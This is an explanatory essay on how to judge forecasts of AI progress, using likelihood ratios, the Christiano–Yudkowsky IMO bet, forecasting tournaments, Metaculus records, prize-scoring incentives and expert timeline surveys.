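Seven resolutions is near the bottom of the expected range, so the number isn't surprisingly high. If anything, the community expected events to come sooner than they did. The bottom band isn't very informative, because the reviewer knew only the quartiles of each forecast and couldn't tell a 1% chance from a 20% one. The other three bands contain 11 questions. The community expected at least 5.75 of them to resolve, and four did.

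This is still weak evidence of overconfidence. If the 11 questions were independent and each had the lowest probability in its band, four or fewer would resolve about 20% of the time. With probabilities in the middle of the bands, this would happen about 3% of the time. Commenters also thought one unresolved question in the top band should already have resolved. Counting it makes five, and with the lowest probabilities, five or fewer would resolve about 43% of the time.

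The comparison has another weakness, which can be seen in that disputed question. A question may be unresolved because the event hasn't happened or because nobody has ruled on it yet. Someone who wrote many of Metaculus's AI questions told the reviewer that up to 40 were overdue and would be resolved within weeks, but 18 months later this hadn't happened. Some of these may not have been date questions. Still, if some of the milestones have been reached, an evaluator who treats every open question as a milestone that hasn't arrived will make forecasters look too optimistic about progress.

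The same review covered 41 resolved by-date questions about AI developments. The community's forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen by their deadlines, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, a result that low would have about a 2.5% chance of occurring, but progress in AI probably affects many of them at once, which makes it less surprising.

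Early resolution can't explain that shortfall, because it adds Yes answers to a record and these questions had too few. It also had little time to distort the result, since all the questions lasted less than a year and half lasted 77 days or less.

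## How much one milestone can show about a forecaster

A single milestone can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast gave the actual outcome zero probability. Early gave a 60.3% chance of arrival within four years, which left a 39.7% chance that four years would pass without the milestone, so that outcome wouldn't refute Early's forecast. But an outcome can still be more probable under one forecast than under another, and the likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable it is.

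### What one arrival does to the odds

To use a likelihood ratio, an evaluator multiplies it by the odds they gave before seeing the outcome. Suppose the evaluator first thinks Early's and Late's distributions are equally likely to be right. An arrival at year four favours Early by 1.75 to 1, so the evaluator's confidence in Early rises from 50% to 64%. If year four passes without the milestone, the ratio is 1.9 to 1 for Late, and confidence in Late rises to 66%. An evaluator who already had good reason to trust one of them would hardly change their mind.

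| Years since the forecasts | If the milestone arrives then | If it still hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 for Early | 1.2 to 1 for Late |
| 4 | 1.75 to 1 for Early | 1.9 to 1 for Late |
| 10 | 1.5 to 1 for Late | 5 to 1 for Late |
| 20 | 7.6 to 1 for Late | 25 to 1 for Late |

A long wait can provide strong evidence for Late, favouring it by more than 20 to 1 after about eighteen and a half years. But this milestone can't provide strong evidence for Early, even if Early is right. No arrival date can favour Early by more than 3.3 to 1, because Late also gave a reasonable chance to an arrival in the first few years.

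If an evaluator knows only that the milestone arrived within four years, the ratio is 2.5 to 1 in favor of Early. Learning that it took the full four years lowers the ratio to 1.75 to 1, because an arrival at the end of the period fits Late's forecast comparatively well.

### The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students attempt six hard problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Google and OpenAI both announced in July 2025 that experimental language models had solved the same five problems, just enough for a gold medal. In an announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, OpenAI said its model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet.

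The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks gave this event a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. The median year was therefore later than 2025 for both groups.

Two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, disagreed about the same milestone in November 2021. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) reported that his final estimate of the chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025 was less than 8%, and that Yudkowsky's was more than 16%. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the figures as exactly 8% and 16%.

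| Forecasts compared | If AI wins gold | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Experts (8.6%) and superforecasters (2.3%) | 3.7 to 1 for the experts | 1.07 to 1 for the superforecasters |
| Yudkowsky (16%) and Christiano (8%) | 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky | 1.1 to 1 for Christiano |

Christiano announced these stakes in advance: one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if an AI won gold, and an eighth of a bit for himself if none did. The stakes are unequal because both men thought gold was unlikely, so its absence would have surprised neither. According to a comment under the post, Christiano later confirmed that the outcome was Yes.

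The experts and Yudkowsky did better than the people they were compared with, but they still thought the gold medal was unlikely. The experts gave it a 9% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. One commenter on Christiano's post had said 30%, explaining that it was just an intuition. That was 1.9 times Yudkowsky's probability and 3.75 times Christiano's. When enough people post guesses, someone will do well by luck.

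The ratio of 2 to 1 applies to the two stated numbers, but much less clearly to the two men's wider views about AI. Another commenter thought 1.05 to 1 was more reasonable, since neither man had spent much effort on the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that neither of them had particularly careful views. A reply in the same thread pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, while people really wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

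The way they chose the question also meant that Christiano risked much more embarrassment than Yudkowsky. In a later statement on Manifold, Christiano blamed part of his error on adverse selection, because the question came from the one of his predictions that Yudkowsky most disagreed with. They had also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he would also risk being surprised, but found no clean disagreement that would resolve soon enough.

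Yudkowsky and Christiano may not have forecast the same event. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, whereas Christiano meant a system built before the contest. Christiano thought he would have given 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. The ratio of Yudkowsky's 16% to Christiano's probability would then fall to 1.6 to 1.

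Christiano had said that an AI winning IMO gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, which roughly doubles the odds. He didn't think it would show much about the value of extrapolating trends, because AI mathematics had almost no trend to extrapolate. Epoch AI was less impressed by the medal. It found the five solved problems no harder than ones that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth much harder than anything they had solved. Anyone forecasting the medal was also partly forecasting the problem set, and Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the contest, had warned that a gold medal could mean very different things depending on which problems came up.

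A conspicuous miss can also mislead people about forecasters in general. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the median forecasts in a different exercise as basically right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. On a fifth, the cybersecurity test Cybench, the median was 20 percentage points too low.

### What a probability for a unique event means

Christiano's 8% was the probability of an event that would either happen or not by 2025, and nobody can rerun those years to see how often it happens. Philosophers disagree about what such a probability means, and their answers affect what an evaluator can say about the forecast.

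On the frequency view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long series of similar cases. Richard von Mises, one of its best-known defenders, argued that it makes no sense to speak of the probability that one particular person will die. An evaluator who agrees can't call Christiano's 8% for the gold medal right or wrong. They can check whether about 8% of the events he gave 8% came true, but they would then be judging his record. If they want a frequency for the medal, they have to choose a series of cases to count, and AI systems' past results in mathematics contests would give a different answer from predictions about AI made four years ahead.

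If a probability is instead a degree of belief, 8% describes how confident Christiano was given what he knew, and the gold medal doesn't make that description false. An evaluator can still criticise the belief, for example for being inconsistent with his other beliefs or for using the evidence badly. Christiano himself thought he had overestimated how hard the task was because it was in a field he knew, and that he had given a lower final number because he wanted to be consistent with his earlier, lower estimates.

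The betting view treats a probability as the price at which a person would take either side of a bet, as the statistician Bruno de Finetti defined it. If Yudkowsky had paid Christiano 12 cents for a promise of a dollar if an AI won gold, each would have expected to gain 4 cents. An AI did win gold, so Yudkowsky would have gained 88 cents. An evaluator can then say who would have lost money, and how much, without deciding whether the loser had been unreasonable. Real betting prices are a less reliable guide to belief when a bet takes years to settle. One trader pushed the Manifold price for the medal down from 58% to 40% and called the bet a steal, but complained that it would lock up the money for a long time.

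A likelihood ratio is calculated from only the two probabilities and the outcome, so someone who accepts probabilities as degrees of belief or betting rates can use it for a single milestone. A strict frequentist would first want each probability to describe something repeatable. Part of Christiano's reasoning met this condition, since he thought that an AI able to solve certain kinds of problem would win gold in 10% to 20% of years, depending on which problems were set.

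### Right, but off on timing

When a predicted date passes without the event, forecasters often say they were right about the event and wrong only about when it would happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years collecting political experts' predictions, listed this "off on timing" defence among the ways experts explained away their failures.

The defence is sometimes fair. If four years pass without the milestone, Early can say that such a wait was fairly likely. Narrow has the same median and could offer the same excuse, but gave such a wait only about a 1 in 2,300 chance. The wait is 1.9 times as likely under Late's forecast as under Early's, and nearly 1,800 times as likely under Late's as under Narrow's, so it counts much more heavily against Narrow than against Early.

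Someone who said only "about three years" could claim afterwards to have meant Early's distribution, and nobody could prove otherwise. Publishing the distribution in advance prevents this, and lets readers calculate how much each year without the milestone counts against the forecast. Each such year multiplies the odds favouring Late over Early by about 1.18. At year ten Early can still say that the milestone is probably about three years away, but by then the odds are 5 to 1 in Late's favour.

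A forecaster who gives a milestone a 90% chance of arriving by a deadline can reasonably call a single miss bad luck, because such forecasts should fail one time in ten. That defence is much weaker if five independent milestones, each given 90%, all miss their deadlines. If the 90% estimates were right, the chance of that was 1 in 100,000.

People who expected a milestone too late can also use this defence. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. His claim doesn't rest on hindsight alone, because it roughly agrees with the 8% probability he published in 2022. The defence is weaker for the superforecasters, who gave the outcome only 2.3%.

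### How many questions it takes

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) points out that each question yields only one outcome, so an evaluator needs many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one. The likelihood ratios determine how many questions are needed.

Suppose one forecaster answers every question in a long series with 70% and another answers every question with 60%. The questions are independent, and 70% is correct. Each Yes multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% forecaster by 0.7/0.6, or 1.17. Each No multiplies them by 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The average change in the logarithm of the odds is therefore

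0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216 per question.

An evaluator who wants odds of 20 to 1 needs a total of ln 20, or about 3.00, which takes about 139 questions on average (3.00 / 0.0216). Because of luck, the evidence after 139 questions still falls short of 20 to 1 about half the time, and the 60% forecaster is ahead about one time in ten.

| Correct forecast | Rival forecast | Independent questions for 20 to 1, on average |
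|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 139 |
| 16% | 8% | 87 |
| 8.6% | 2.3% | 58 |
| Early's 60.3% for arrival within four years | Late's 24.2% | 11 |
| Early's whole distribution | Late's whole distribution | 6 |

Even if Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right, it would take 87 questions like the Olympiad one to show this at odds of 20 to 1. Christiano acknowledged that such updates are slow and that a larger set of bets would have been better.

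Early and Late are much easier to tell apart because they disagree strongly. Exact dates provide more information than answers to four-year questions, so the evaluator needs only six milestones instead of eleven. But the evaluator must wait for all six to arrive, which takes an average of 10.6 years if Early is right.

### When one cause moves every milestone

All these sample sizes assume independent questions, and AI milestones aren't independent. Faster chips, more investment or a better training method can bring many of them forward at once. If the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, then n questions carry about as much information about average accuracy as

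n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average outcome. With 41 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the result is 41/13, or about 3. Adding more questions hardly helps, because with that correlation the figure can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.3.

To see what a correlation of 0.3 means, suppose AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of 41 milestones has a 77% chance of meeting its deadline if progress is fast, and a 23% chance if it is slow. An honest forecaster who doesn't know which it will be gives every milestone 50%. About 32 milestones will arrive on time if progress is fast and about nine if it is slow, so the forecaster will look badly calibrated either way. The evaluator will mostly have learned from the 41 outcomes whether progress was fast.

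A bold forecaster could bet on fast progress and give every milestone a 77% chance of arriving on time. If 32 of the 41 do, multiplying the likelihood ratios as though the questions were independent gives odds of about 920 to 1 in favour of the bold forecast over the honest one. The correct odds are about 2 to 1, because the bold forecaster was certain of fast progress, the honest one gave it a 50% chance, and both would make the same forecasts if they knew the pace.

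Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe the same gamble in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, using questions that depend on a US presidential election. A forecaster who assumes the same winner in every answer has a good chance of ranking first, while an honest forecaster who averages over both possible winners probably won't. They warn that the top-ranked forecaster in a large field is therefore likely to be overrated.

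On three other AI benchmarks in the tournament, the experts also gave the actual outcomes 2 to 3.5 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four results reflect how quickly AI systems improved after 2022, so they aren't independent. If their correlation is 0.3, the four questions carry about as much information as two independent ones, and the combined ratio would be nearer 10 to 1.

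Correlation also weakens the evidence from the 41 by-date questions on Metaculus, where fewer developments happened than the forecasts implied. With a correlation of 0.3 between questions, the chance of so few happening rises from about 2.5% to roughly 30%, so the shortfall would be little evidence of overconfidence. The true correlation could be higher or lower, and it may differ between pairs of questions.

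Paleka and colleagues give an extreme example in which 100 questions depend on one event, the election of a Pope. Each question asks whether a particular cardinal will be elected, and only one can be. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five favourites wins, so events given 10% happen 20% of the time, and this forecaster looks worse calibrated despite knowing more. Treating the election as one event avoids the mistake, because the second forecaster gave the winner ten times as much probability as the first did.

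Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each, so that one surprise can't decide every result. For AI milestones, an evaluator could collect new forecasts every two years and score each set over the following two. The periods might still share a long-run trend, but forecasters could adjust for each period's surprises before the next began. An evaluator could also ask for probabilities conditional on the pace of progress, such as the chance of a milestone if spending on AI doubles and the chance if it stays flat. The honest forecaster in the example would then report 77% if progress is fast, 23% if it is slow, and a 50% chance of each pace. The evaluator could judge the forecast of the pace separately from those of the milestones.

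## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organizers score their answers and rank the participants. The scores are comparable because everyone forecasts the same events. Most tournaments about AI use questions about what will have happened by a fixed date, such as how high the best score on a benchmark will be at the end of the year. Someone who underestimates that benchmark score also expects the matching milestone later than it arrives.

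Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. But many contestants want to finish first, and reporting different probabilities can give them a better chance of doing so.

### Why prizes for the top places reward misreporting

Suppose two people compete for one prize on a single question, and the better Brier score wins. One of them believes the chance of Yes is 80% and knows her rival will report 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the answer is No, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 91%, she wins when the answer is Yes, so her chance of winning rises to 80%. Her expected Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.160 to 0.172.

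Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, use much the same example and note that real contestants behave this way. In 2017 the data-science site Kaggle ran a contest to forecast US college basketball games. The winner said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The prize needn't be money. The Good Judgment Project gave its top 2% the title of superforecaster and paid for them to attend a conference.

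Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding questions to a tournament doesn't always remove the incentive to misreport, even though it reduces the role of luck. In their counterexample, the best forecaster gains by hedging, which means reporting probabilities closer to 50% than she believes.

For example, suppose she knows that each of twelve independent events has a 90% chance of happening, and her only rival reports 50% every time. The rival's total Brier score is always 3.

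| Events that fail to happen | Her total if she reports 90% | Her total if she reports 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 3.08 |

The forecaster loses if four or more events fail to happen when she reports honestly, but only if five or more fail to happen when she hedges. Hedging therefore cuts her chance of losing from 2.6% to 0.4%, but it worsens her expected total from 1.08 to 1.56.

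Monroe and colleagues show that with 32 or more such questions, reporting 70% still gives a better chance of winning than any set of reports close to 90%. The advantage is tiny, since honest reports would win more than 99.9% of the time. But the organiser still receives forecasts 20 percentage points away from what the best forecaster believes.

They also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each thinks they have a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and about the outcomes. A very long tournament can violate the first condition, because the better forecaster pulls too far ahead.

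### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks the winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative. Such a rule has only a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a report can't affect who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster's chance of winning is

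1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. This makes the chance of winning itself a proper score. The forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of beating her rival if she is honest and a 49.9% chance if she reports 91%.

The lottery encourages honest forecasts but is not very good at picking the best forecaster, because nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, or about 1.2% in a tournament with 169 people. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

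This guarantee may not hold in an AI tournament, because AI questions usually aren't independent. The proof that the second version rewards honesty also holds only if contestants treat the questions as independent. Monroe and colleagues say that organisers rarely use either version and still give the prize to the contestant with the highest total score.

### How Metaculus divides its prizes

Metaculus splits its prize money among many contestants. Since March 2024, it has added up each contestant's Peer scores, counting skipped questions as zero, and paid contestants in proportion to the square of their total. Contestants with negative totals receive nothing.

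| Total Peer score | Share if prizes followed the total | Share under the squared rule |
|---|---|---|
| +300 | 50% | 64% |
| +200 | 33% | 29% |
| +100 | 17% | 7% |
| −600 | 0% | 0% |

Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, explains that Metaculus rejected simple proportional shares because they would have spread the prize money too thinly. Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores* reports that under the previous rule, a single user sometimes won more than 90% of the prize pool. When Metaculus applied the previous rule and the new squared rule to past tournaments, the top forecaster's average share fell from 41% under the old rule to 21% under the new one, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%. The squared rule also penalises late arrivals, since someone who joins halfway through and collects half as many points gets a quarter as much prize money.

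Squaring still gives people a reason to gamble. A contestant heading for a total of +100 might find a bet that is equally likely to leave her with 0 or +200. Her expected total would stay the same, but the expected square of her total would double from 10,000 to 20,000. Someone heading for a negative total has even less to lose.

Metaculus calls the rule "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, because the expected square of a total score equals the square of the expected total plus the variance. Suppose a contestant gains 5 points per question on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Over 20 questions, the square of the expected total is 10,000 and the variance is 50,000, so luck contributes most of the expected square. Over 400 questions, the figures are 4 million and 1 million, and raising the average matters much more.

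This argument fails if the questions' outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two of her scores, the variance of her total over 400 questions would be about 121 million, thirty times the square of her average total. That rewards betting every answer on fast AI progress. Metaculus gives less weight to questions that it considers highly correlated, which reduces the problem if the organisers can spot the correlation in advance.

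A few forecasters who take big risks can dominate a leaderboard, but they have much less effect on the median of a large group. The group median is therefore better evidence of what people expected from AI than the winners' forecasts are.

### Benchmark surprises from 2021 to 2025

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised some of the first forecasting contests about AI benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that forecasters in 2021 expected the best score on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7% in June 2022. The actual score was about 50%, a level they had expected in 2025, so the milestone came roughly three years early. Progress was slower than forecast, however, on a test of whether image-recognition systems could withstand deliberate interference. The MATH forecasts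 for June 2023, made after the 2022 result, were much closer.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked a wider range of questions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months in 2022, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged the groups so that each side could try to persuade the other. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the organisers promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates.

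By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability for the outcome | Experts' probability for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |

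The superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes, including the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal, an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Discussion with the experts had not brought the superforecasters' estimates close to the experts' estimates, which were themselves too cautious.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts did better on AI, but on climate technology both groups were too optimistic and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

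One possible explanation is that the AI experts understood AI better. Another is that people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it, which would have helped the AI experts and hurt the climate experts. Four correlated AI outcomes are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

Two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend, matched or beat the typical participant. The institute says the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so their performance isn't strong evidence that a formula would have predicted the AI results. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

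More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A Yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a No would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### Did the Metaculus community beat chance?

In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its own forecasts on AI after critics described them as close to chance. Across 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.207, and the weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The critics had relied on a score of 0.237 from a smaller set of questions.

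A Brier score of 0.207 can be good or bad, depending on how uncertain the events were. Even a forecaster who reports the correct probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%.

Metaculus ran a simulation in which each question resolved Yes with exactly the probability the community had given it. The simulated score was worse than the community's real score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score was therefore compatible with perfect calibration, but also with moderate errors. The simulation treated the questions as independent, and allowing for shared causes would make the result even less conclusive.

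Metaculus calculated a less than 0.1% chance that luck explained the community's lead over a flat forecast on numerical and date questions. But 50% and a flat distribution are low standards. Anyone who knows that benchmark scores usually rise can beat a forecast that treats every score as equally likely. The existential risk tournament set a higher standard by comparing participants' forecasts with a trend, and most participants didn't meet it.

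The review also included questions about AI laws, company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus acknowledges that a good record across this mix doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. A forecaster could predict legislation well and still be wrong about when a system will reach a milestone.

### Human forecasters against AI forecasters

Since 2024 Metaculus has also run tournaments in which AI systems make the forecasts. Metaculus reports that 54 developers entered bots in the tournament for the second quarter of 2025, which had 348 questions and $30,000 in prizes. Ten of its Pro Forecasters, people with excellent records on the site, answered 96 of the same questions.

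*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of 11 of its analyses, compares a team of the best bots with a team of Pros over four quarters. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Quarter | Bots' score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
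| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

On yes-or-no questions, a gap of 20 points means the Pros typically gave about 1.2 times as much probability to what happened as the bots did. The gap didn't shrink over the year, but the questions changed each quarter and the intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that the bots got worse. According to the review, individual bots were still behind the Pros in May 2026, although newer models had been improving steadily.

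Bots look stronger in open contests, but their rank can depend on how many questions the other entrants answer. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 Cup, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, in the top 3%. Many entrants answered only a few questions and so had little chance of building up a high total. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, which put it in the bottom half.

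Some researchers have claimed that AI systems already match superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that these claims are unreliable because most come from tests on questions whose answers were already known. A model might have seen the answer in its training data or found it through a search engine that returned later articles. Testing models on questions that are still open avoids this problem.

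The date when bots overtake the best human forecasters is itself an AI milestone. Extending the trend on Metaculus puts it at about June 2027. A similar projection by the Forecasting Research Institute, based on its benchmark ForecastBench, gives November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The two projections use different questions and different versions of the bots, so they aren't for quite the same event.

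All these comparisons mix AI with many other topics. They suggest that the best human forecasters were still better than bots overall, but they don't show which are better at forecasting AI progress.

### Do forecasters systematically underestimate AI?

After the benchmark surprises of 2021 to 2025, many people concluded that forecasters always underestimate AI. A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends, provides a more recent test of this view. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) says that 421 people took part between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, forecasting where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

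| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each result were independent and equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least four would be above it about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the group was too cautious.

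Measurement details also affect how accurate the forecasts appear. Epoch AI described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, and later revised that score up to 72.6%. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and two other leading models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. Forecasters seem to have been too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, but flawed tests that OpenAI later found may have lowered the scores.

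Some of the Cybench error arose because several respondents were forecasting what companies would report as well as what their models could do. They thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test because doing so would attract scrutiny.

These respondents were also unusual. AI Digest found them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They forecast only about a year ahead, and OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The superforecasters of 2022 forecast two or three years ahead, before most people had used a chatbot. The 2025 group's better results could therefore reflect its views about AI, the shorter forecasting period, or lessons from earlier mistakes.

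Forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were wrong in both directions.

| Measure | Starting figure given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had expected the same growth rate from that figure, their median would have been about $21.8 billion, still well short of the result, because revenue had grown nearly fivefold in a year.

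Public concern about AI barely rose, although the median respondent expected it to quadruple. People who follow AI closely may have overestimated how much everyone else would think about it. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents chose a round number such as 1% or 2%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to show much. The outcomes also depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own models. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

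Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. People usually expect the opposite errors, and those who think benchmarks exaggerate AI's usefulness would have expected revenue to disappoint.

Revenue shows that customers were paying for AI, but not how much work it did for them or whether it made them more productive. Revenue can also grow fivefold but can't fall by more than 100%. So even if forecasters' medians were too low only half the time, their largest errors, which are the ones people remember, would tend to be underestimates.

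The claim that forecasters systematically underestimate AI progress best fits the mathematics and language benchmarks of 2021 to 2025. It doesn't fit the Metaculus by-date questions about AI, where fewer developments happened than the community expected, or the survey's question about public concern. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new survey that again covers benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Its respondents had seen the 2025 results, so the survey will test whether forecasters corrected or overcorrected their revenue estimates.

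## Expert surveys of AI timelines

A survey can reach thousands of AI researchers who would never enter a forecasting tournament, and the surveyors can repeat the same questions every few years. But each respondent usually gives only three numbers about a milestone. Before anyone can score the result, the surveyors have to turn those numbers into probability distributions and combine them, and how they do this can move the median by decades.

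### Two ways to ask for a date

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Its fourth report is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026), from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The survey's best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to consider when this would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it.

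AI Impacts asks a random half of its respondents for the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. It asks the other half for the probability that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from the 2023 survey.

| Years ahead | Respondents who gave years | Respondents who gave probabilities |
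|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | not asked |
| 10 | not asked | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | not asked | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | not asked |

Respondents were randomly assigned to a form, so the gap at 20 years must come almost entirely from the wording. The gap is big enough to affect a Brier score. If HLMI arrives within 20 years, the first group's 50% gets 0.25 and the second group's 30% gets 0.49. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.25 and 0.09. Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, and these reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years in the first group and 34 in the second. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, asking for probabilities also produced later dates.

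A proper scoring rule rewards people for reporting what they believe, which assumes they have a settled belief to report. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on AI timelines "undefined or unstable". AI Impacts pools two groups who were asked differently worded questions, so its published date is a compromise between wordings as well as between people.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

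The two groups answered at different points, so pooling their answers requires a full curve for each respondent. Grace and colleagues use gamma distributions, which are skewed curves with two adjustable parameters. Such a curve can pass exactly through two of a respondent's points but usually not all three, so they choose the curve that minimizes the squared errors in probability.

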